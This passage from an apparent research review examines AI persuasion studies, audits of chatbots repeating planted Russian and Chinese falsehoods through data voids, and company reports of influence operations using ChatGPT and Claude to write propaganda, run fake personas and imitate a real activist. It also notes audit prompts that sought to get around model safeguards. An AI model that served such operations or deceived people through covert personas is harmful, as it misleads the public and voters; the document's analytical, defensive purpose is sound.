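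This advantage shrank as the quiz went on. At first, people followed Claude's advice about 13 points more often than they followed the human persuaders' advice, but the gap narrowed by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had firmly rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. A follow-up experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 found no overall advantage over human persuaders, though the model was better than they were at misleading participants. Quiz answers differ from political convictions, but the decline suggests that operators who keep one account talking to the same reader may lose influence over time. Political claims are often harder to check than trivia, so readers may take longer to lose trust.

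Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human opponents. These were the most persuasive members of the public, selected through a four-round tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

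| Persuader | Shift towards its position, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

No individual person reliably beat the AI. Its advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages to match the debaters', checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

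This dependence on speed limits what a covert account can gain. A persona that posts 300 well-informed words within a second looks like a program, so an operator who wants to avoid suspicion has to give up the speed that put the models ahead of the experts. But influence operations don't employ world champions, so ordinary members of the public are a more relevant comparison. Even the slowed-down models were about twice as persuasive as they were, and an operator can run thousands of such conversations at once.

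The newer results differ from those of 2023 and 2024. Messages from GPT-4 Turbo were no more persuasive than those written by people, and an earlier study of Claude 3.5 found it neither significantly more nor less persuasive than human campaign material. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, four models from 2025 raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a professional campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chat ran to seven rounds, with more than 600 words from the model. Much of the change since GPT-4 may therefore come from using models in conversation, not only from the models themselves.

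### Lasting opinions and actions

Shifts in opinion fade, but not completely. After a month, about two fifths of GPT-4o's effect in *Levers* remained, as did about a third of the effect in the American election experiment. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An operator who wants to affect a vote would therefore do best to reach people shortly before it or repeatedly.

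Persuading people to act works differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

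The models and methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts was the best method for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Getting supporters to act may suit an influence operation better than changing opinions. The Russian operators who organised two opposing protests in Houston in 2016 only had to get people who already agreed with each side onto the street.

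The expert study found a similar result for donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. When participants had a new chance to donate four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

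### The same ability against falsehoods

Models can also talk people out of beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people who believed conspiracy theories and give them evidence against the particular version each person described. The participants' belief fell and was still lower two months later. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials, in which belief in conspiracy theories fell by 0.45 standard deviations on average. That is slightly more than the effect Velez and colleagues found for their own open conversation about basic income.

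The correction doesn't depend on people trusting the model as a neutral machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that it worked even when people thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite seeming like AI. This helps people who want to correct falsehoods, but it also means that a propagandist could hide the model behind a persona without losing its persuasive power.

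In the quiz experiment, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15 when it argued against the truth, so the effect on the public depends largely on who uses the model and for what. People who correct falsehoods have a harder task because a believer has to agree to discuss the belief with them, while a propagandist can join a conversation already under way.

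### Paid participants and ordinary life

Nearly all these experiments paid people to take part, which guaranteed the model an audience that an operator would not have. In *Levers*, participants could leave after two rounds without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, which partly answers this objection. But they had already set time aside for a survey, and Hackenburg and his colleagues themselves say that getting people to sustain such discussions outside a survey is a critical bottleneck.

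In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert assistant's effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36. This was partly because the instruction to persuade raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by only about 50 percentage points. Adjusting for this doubles the estimated effect to 0.068, which is still only a fifth of 0.36, so most of the gap must come from how weak each attempt was. The covert assistant's sentences about basic income came to 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they interrupted a discussion of something else.

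After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the assistant's home page to create more opportunities. Elections would have given them even fewer opportunities, since they came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which did not openly try to persuade them. A hidden instruction to present social media favourably moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert remarks about basic income. More than half of the shift remained three weeks later. An influence operation that argues about its subject in a political forum is closer to this test than to the one on basic income, though it still has to get people to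 reply.

Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The petitions and donations count against this, because both required people to give something up, although the donations came from money the researchers had just given them. Politeness also doesn't easily explain the results of the follow-up after five to ten months. Few people would remember which answer would have pleased the researchers, and the AI's effect was still larger than that of the human persuaders.

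Participants usually know that they are talking to an AI, and in the election experiments they also knew it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. This probably makes people more resistant, if anything. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the model was politically biased. A covert account avoids that suspicion, so the experiments may understate what an operator could achieve. But they may also overstate it, because almost none of them let the other side answer, whereas a voter in an election may hear the opposing argument from a friend soon afterward.

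For months, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They wanted to test persuasion outside an artificial setting. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's members had not agreed to take part, its rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The experiment became public in 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish the study.

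In a preliminary summary, the researchers reported that the AI's comments had changed minds several times as often as people's comments, but this is weak evidence. They never released a full account that others could check. They counted how often users publicly credited a comment with changing their view, which does not measure what anyone believed a week later. They also compared the AI's comments with those of ordinary users, who had chosen which posts to answer and how much effort to make. Finally, people who post on r/changemyview have asked strangers to change their minds, which few targets of propaganda do.

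## When the model reads planted falsehoods

An operator who wants to persuade people through conversation first has to get them to talk. People already bring questions to assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and many assistants search the web before they answer. If an operator publishes a false story where an assistant will find it, the assistant may repeat the story to a user who trusts the assistant. The operator doesn't need to use a language model. This route bears mainly on the premise about reach and added effect (5). According to the Social Science Research Council's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI*, about 10 percent of Americans now get news from chatbots at least sometimes.

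### How a false story becomes an answer

The route depends on what researchers call a data void, a topic on which little reliable material exists. Suppose someone asks an assistant that searches the web whether Russian troops have taken a certain Ukrainian village. A real battle would probably have produced reports from both sides, but if there was no battle, the only pages on the subject may be the fabricated ones, since journalists seldom report that a village has not been captured. An invented event therefore creates its own data void, which lasts until somebody publishes a denial. The model bases its answer on the search results, and will mislead the user if it does not include a warning.

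*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study by the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit company, describes a real case. In July 2026, Russian state media falsely reported that Russian forces had taken the village of Volnoye, and no mainstream outlet covered the claim. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, repeated the claim and cited the Russian defence ministry as its source, but gave no warning. Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated it, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation.

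A data void can also be limited to one language. Lin and Blachez (2026) of NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. When asked typical questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the higher rate in Mandarin to the influence of Chinese state content on Mandarin-language websites.

Reliable publishers sometimes keep AI companies out, which leaves a chatbot that respects their restrictions with fewer good pages to set against a planted one. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* reports that Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers about the news, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The BBC's restrictions on automated copying probably explain this difference at least as much as the quality of each chatbot's search.

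### Search results, training data and intent

An operator can try to plant falsehoods in search results or in models' training data. A page planted for search can work as soon as a search engine lists it, and it stops working when it disappears or better pages outrank it. A page planted for training has no effect until a developer collects it, fails to filter it out and trains a new model on it, along with an enormous amount of other text. If it does have an effect, deleting the page won't undo that effect, and the model may repeat the falsehood without a link to its source.

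People often call both methods "LLM grooming", but most of the published evidence concerns search. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a chatbot that cited an article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published this example only two weeks later, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article by searching.

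Intent is harder to establish. The assistant's developer doesn't mean to deceive anyone, and the people who wrote the page may not have had chatbots in mind. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from stories that spread so widely that they end up in search results anyway. It puts stories from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 in the second group.

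The best-known suspected case of grooming is the Pravda network, which had about 150 websites in early 2025 and has nearly 300 now, according to Decode39. The sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of the English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network was aimed at AI models rather than human readers. It also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

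In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Low readership doesn't show whether a website is aimed at language models, since a site made of automatic translations might just fail to attract readers.

### Why the audits disagree

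The Global Disinformation Index built its questions from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. It analysed 128 answers about contested or false claims from each of the two models. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent. However, these figures include answers in which the model named the source and warned the reader, as Claude did on Volnoye. The table shows the share of each model's 128 answers that treated the claim in each way, calculated from the published percentages.

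| What the answer did with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

Claude therefore presented a contested or false claim as true in about one answer in five, and Mistral in about one in three. When the researchers asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

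The study was meant to test a way to probe data voids and used only questions that fell into one, so these numbers don't describe ordinary use. AI companies also object that such audits don't test what the public uses. When the British think tank Demos published a study of chatbots and Russian propaganda in July 2026, OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the researchers had used a retired model, available only through its developer interface. Mistral distinguished the raw models in the study from its finished assistant.

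NewsGuard's March 2025 audit produced a lower figure, with ten chatbots repeating 15 false claims from the Pravda network in 33.55 percent of 450 answers. For each claim, NewsGuard used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request intended to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the model's safeguards. It counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot urged caution. Only 56 of the answers linked to false stories on the network's sites.

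Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those 34 used the site to support the false claim. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced no links to Pravda sites in 96 answers. Questions modelled on obscure stories found only on those sites produced 20 links in 160 answers, and questions taken from NewsGuard's audit produced 14 in 160. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda sites when they can't find anything better, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

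This pattern fits the data-void explanation, but an operator who filled data voids on purpose would also succeed mainly with obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues reply that such an operator would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But a network that republishes everything will cover many obscure topics, whatever its owners intend. NewsGuard's co-chief executive has also blamed data voids (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*), so the two sides largely agree on the mechanism.

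The wording of a question matters as well as its subject. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots said he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and told the chatbots to begin with yes or no. Someone who has just read the false story is more likely to ask why he banned the network, while someone who doubts the story is more likely to ask whether he did.

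The largest audit is Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Greene and Shapiro report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) that fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with a Kremlin narrative, even when the question was based on that narrative. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

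| Audit | Source of the questions | What the audit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Disinformation Index | Topics chosen because they were data voids | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims, a third of them in requests for misinformation | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |
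| Alyukov and colleagues | A mixture of broad and obscure claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |

A short calculation shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Let *q* be the share of users' questions that fall into a data void, *a* the share of those that get a false answer, and *b* the same share for all other questions. The overall rate of false answers is

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

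If *a* is 34 percent, as in Mistral's answers in the table above, and we assume *b* is 1 percent, the overall rate is 34 percent when every question falls into a void and about 1.3 percent when one in a hundred does. The AI companies could estimate *q* from their own records, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots. But a low average would not rule out serious harm if many people asked about the same invented event on the same day.

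### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. The man accused Talarico of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people watched it within a day, before X suspended the account. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516.

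The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, were repeating the claim. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the American government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the election in September.

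The data void lasted only a day, but even a short gap matters when people are already voting. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), a fact check published on 21 October, reported that the real former student had said he was not the man in the video.

Brandt argues that the chatbots gave the claim the authority of an answer and could spread it further than a post could. The case supports the point about authority better than the one about reach. NewsGuard had asked the chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, and a voter who asked that had probably already heard about the video. So the chatbots may have introduced few people to the accusation but confirmed it to some who were trying to check it. Nobody has published how many voters asked, and the video had reached a large audience without the chatbots. Brandt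 also doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

### What a better model changes

A better model can notice that every report of an event comes from one government, as Claude did with Volnoye. Some evidence suggests that chatbots already handle such stories better than a page of links does. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026). *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent), while search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15 percent). A search engine failed if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links.

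Newer models are not always better at resisting propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian test of 60 models in which Claude models came top, while even Mistral's newest model ranked in the bottom third. Another Claude model graded the answers, which may have favoured the Claude models, although disinformation experts had validated its grading.

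Even an excellent model can't retrieve a correction that nobody has written. Abu-Fadel also reports on research by Morgan Wack and others, in which models rejected false narratives 93 percent of the time when a certified fact-checker had addressed the narrative and 76 percent when none had. Some of this gap may arise because fact-checkers choose claims that are easier to refute.

Removing bad pages may achieve less than adding good ones. When the Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. Yet Claude agreed with the false or contested claims about as often as before. Other sites often carry the same stories. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

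Users may also check less as the answers improve. Suppose a model gives false answers to 10 percent of questions on some topic, and half its users check and discover the error. The model then misleads users 5 percent of the time. A better model that is wrong only 5 percent of the time misleads them just as often if nobody checks. How much people's habits change in practice is unknown, and checking isn't always easy. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, but the story came from a video that imitated the magazine. In a data void, a user who searches by hand may find only the same planted pages that the model used.

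## How real influence operations have used language models

OpenAI and Anthropic are best placed to see what propagandists ask language models to do, because they can examine how people use their models. Both publish reports on influence operations they have caught. In most of these cases, people ran the operation and used the model to write, translate or do office work. In a few, the model also planned campaigns or decided what individual accounts should do.

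### Writing and translation

OpenAI first reported on influence operations that used its models in May 2024, when it described five. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* says their operators used the models to write comments and articles in several languages, invent names and biographies for accounts, do research, fix simple code, and translate and proofread text. One Russian network had a model fix a program that posted automatically on Telegram and write the comments it posted, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, used the models to write articles and comments and to invent people.

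None of the five operations relied entirely on AI. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, as saying the operators mixed AI text with human writing. He added that AI did not help with their main problem, distribution. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that no operation scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the spread of an operation's content from 1 to 6.

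Chinese operations used ChatGPT in similar ways in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that one translated long articles critical of the United States into Spanish and placed them on Latin American news sites, sometimes as paid content. Another, which OpenAI named Sneer Review, attacked a Taiwanese video game. KPBS (2025) reports that the operators had ChatGPT write critical comments about the game and then an article claiming the game faced a widespread backlash. They also had it write a performance review of their work, which described procedures that closely matched their accounts' behaviour.

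The next table covers five later operations, drawn from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The operation names are OpenAI's.

| Operation | What ChatGPT did | What people did | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone: users in several countries defending a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina | Wrote and translated articles, wrote comments on them | Ran Facebook pages posing as news outlets, set daily quotas for posts | Typical posts drew fewer than ten reactions; some articles appeared on Argentinian news sites |
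| No Bell: a user probably in Russia, writing about African politics | Wrote articles and posts | A manager edited the drafts; articles appeared under the name of an invented academic | One page had about 3,000 followers; African news sites published the articles |
| Fish Food: users linked to the Russian network Rybar | Wrote and translated posts, edited proposals for campaigns in Africa | Ran accounts that already had followers | Between 57 and 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
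| Data Center Bandwagon: probably a Chinese company working for provincial governments | Wrote comments, made images, helped with code and work reports | Chose the subject and posed as Americans | Little or no engagement |
| Tech and Tariffs: users probably in China | Wrote comments, drew cartoons, edited work reports | Chose the message and the politicians to show | Little or no engagement; no spread beyond X |

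These cases support part of the premise about writing (1). In Trolling Stone, a hired operator in Pakistan gave instructions in English and most of the others used Russian, but the posts were in Argentinian Spanish. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that models would help operators who did not know their audience's language. It is less clear how much labour the operators saved, because OpenAI cannot see how many writers they would otherwise have hired.

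Fish Food provides an unusual comparison, because one request produced seven posts and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The post with the most views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of each account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI. Differences in wording may also have played a part, but they are unlikely to explain a more than two-thousandfold gap in views.

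### Fake institutions and real employees

In three operations that OpenAI reported between August and October 2026, the operators put much of their effort into organisations and identities that looked independent. They used ChatGPT in a supporting role in each operation.

The International Burke Institute called itself an expert community based in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles that the institute's website associated with experts and found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet. One was about migration policy, but the site attributed it to a professor of food science. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the website, as well as replies to real users of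 Substack, a publishing platform. A few people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, though OpenAI could not determine their relationship with the operators.

Most of the posts had few views, while the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators filled the website mostly with copied articles, as DC Weekly's operators had done before they started using a language model. Copying also gave them work by real scholars, which a model could not provide and which would hold up if a visitor read it closely.

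OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes the other two. In the Russian operation, known as Dark Clark, a research organisation called the Social Research Center recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the organisation's published material seemed to be original research by these employees. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of these claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

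According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them using it for campaign content. OpenAI nevertheless rated Dark Clark 5 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted, so how much of the work a model does is a poor guide to an operation's reach.

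The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used seven invented journalists to offer articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. It used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft the pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments, which got little attention. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished by about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

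NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, in both operations, campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. An editor had to accept each of the Iranian articles, and a model could help by polishing the pitch. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

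### Planning and management

Some operators have also tried to use a model to plan a campaign. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help design an operation against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found matching posts online, but almost nobody had responded to them.

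The user's other reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. According to one, 300 people worked on influence operations in a single province. The programme reportedly used Chinese open-weight models to monitor and profile targets, translate and write, while people harassed dissidents online and offline. One unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not confirm all these claims. If the staffing figures are roughly right, the programme still employed hundreds of people even with access to models.

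Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used Claude, all of which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of them, the model helped people who already had a message, an organisation or a network of accounts.

| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts, and recommended whom to dismiss | Supplied the talking points and ran the station | Daily FM broadcasts; local news outlets carried some content |
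| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Turned source material into finished articles and broadcast text | Chose the framing; established outlets published the results | About 2,000 views for one matched Telegram post; some text went on air |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Wrote manuals, campaign plans, personas and content | Directed the campaigns; dozens of activists repackaged material for one of them | Content appeared on several platforms |
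| A campaign supporting the Kenyan government | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | One person chose the messages and hashtags | No spread beyond the operation's own network |
| An operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote briefings, human rights reports and testimony for the United Nations, and profiled politicians | One person supplied the mission and topics; the network had about 300 accounts | Activity on several platforms; Anthropic could not confirm any effect on policy |

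Some of the work in the radio operation was staff management rather than writing propaganda. The operator had Claude draw up job descriptions, a scoring system for employees' articles and a disciplinary procedure, then asked it which employees to keep. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories with anonymous sources.

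Anthropic argues that, without the model, the Iranian institutions would have needed a fully staffed office to produce their plans and manuals. It is plausible that writing that much text would have required one, but more text does not necessarily make a campaign more effective. No published comparison shows whether the model's plans worked better than those the institutions would have written themselves.

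### Factories for articles and accounts

The largest publishing network in Anthropic's report belonged to a customer that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network had about 70 fake news websites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. Claude wrote new articles and rewrote real ones to suit different countries and political positions. People set up the websites and apparently chose their political positions based on who was paying.

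The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, several of them published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, each in a tone suited to its region. Generating all 8,913 articles with a model would have cost almost nothing, compared with roughly $134,000 to commission them at about $15 each, the price that Williams and colleagues took from a Chinese content service.

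Most of the articles that Anthropic identified had little visible engagement, and the company found no sign of spread beyond the network. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before the operation could build an audience. But the sites dated from mid-2025 and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network probably had at least a few months to find readers.

A smaller operation in Bangladesh automated more of the process. One person, using 29 Claude accounts in turn, ran a program that requested invented news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. The operator requested at least 1,500 headlines, in about 100 batches, to promote the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them on YouTube. Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms, but no evidence that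 they reached a wider audience.

The Bangladeshi system could run for long periods with little supervision, but it was more like a production line than an agent, because it made each batch the same way whether viewers had liked or ignored the last one. CounterCloud, the experimental system from 2023, was more flexible in that it chose which news articles to answer.

In a Malaysian operation, Claude's main contribution was software. Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that sold a platform for manipulating elections. Claude helped build tools to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, manage about a thousand fake X accounts and rewrite news for a fake outlet. People chose which politicians to support or attack and looked for customers. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views, but Anthropic could not verify them,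 and there was no evidence that the content had reached authentic communities. An operator who loses access to the model may still benefit from this kind of help, because software written by a model can often run without it.

### Memory and decisions about accounts

The clearest case of external memory in a real operation involves the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an Iranian opposition movement in exile. People linked to the MEK used a shared agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude and kept long-term memory files. The files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, and one person added the movement's founding doctrine for others to use. The agent could therefore keep producing content without a person directing every session, though people still reviewed its work and a committee had to approve it.

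The operators also had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic could tell, did not know the account was AI-assisted. The network used nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic did not measure whether the conversations changed anyone's mind, and could not confirm how many real people engaged with the network's other accounts.

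This case supports the premise about memory (2) as a description of what operators can build. It also differs from most experiments on personalised messages, in which people read an anonymous text or talked to a stranger. The activist's contacts already knew him, so the agent could use his relationships as well as his style, though how much that helped is unknown.

In an earlier case from 2025, the model had more control over individual accounts. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025) describes a commercial influence service that used Claude to run 100 distinct personas on Facebook and X. The operators kept a structured record of each persona's activity and political views. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* reports that these records helped keep the personas consistent across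 languages and platforms, and that the personas often answered accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm.

The service, which ran at least four separate campaigns, also used Claude to decide when a persona should comment on, like or share a real person's post. If a user complained about energy prices, for example, the system could compare the post with the persona's record and the client's aims, then have Claude choose one of these responses or none. People still set the clients' aims.

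The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. This does not prove that the service failed, because Anthropic judged that it favoured long-term relationships over viral posts. The number of interactions does not prove that it succeeded either, because an account can like thousands of posts without influencing the people who wrote them. Comparing the personas with a similar set that followed fixed rules would have shown whether Claude's choices made any difference.

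### GoLaxy's documents

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University made public leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a more ambitious system, which collected social media data, profiled people, and used the Chinese model DeepSeek to write content suited to each person. The company had files on 117 members of the United States Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also describe work on Hong Kong and on Taiwan's 2024 election.

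GoLaxy denied building a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, or working on elections. If the files on politicians are genuine, they are good evidence that the company collected this data, but they don't show that a model wrote to the politicians' followers or that anyone replied. The claims about realistic personas that adapt to each reader come from the company's description of its own product, which it had an incentive to make sound effective. The Turkish company behind the Malaysian platform had the same incentive when it advertised its system as "military-grade".

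To prove that GoLaxy's system worked as described, investigators would need to trace real posts to it and find out how much of the content people had changed or approved. OpenAI and Anthropic can do part of this for their own models by matching text that a customer generated with text that appeared online. Outsiders have no such record for a model that GoLaxy ran itself, so the leak is better evidence of what the company wanted to sell than of what it had used.

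### The 200,000 accounts on X

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. The network resembled the machine-run operations people had feared, and some of its accounts argued about AI, but only about 200 had posted about American data centres and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, the accounts' reach or what the rest were doing.

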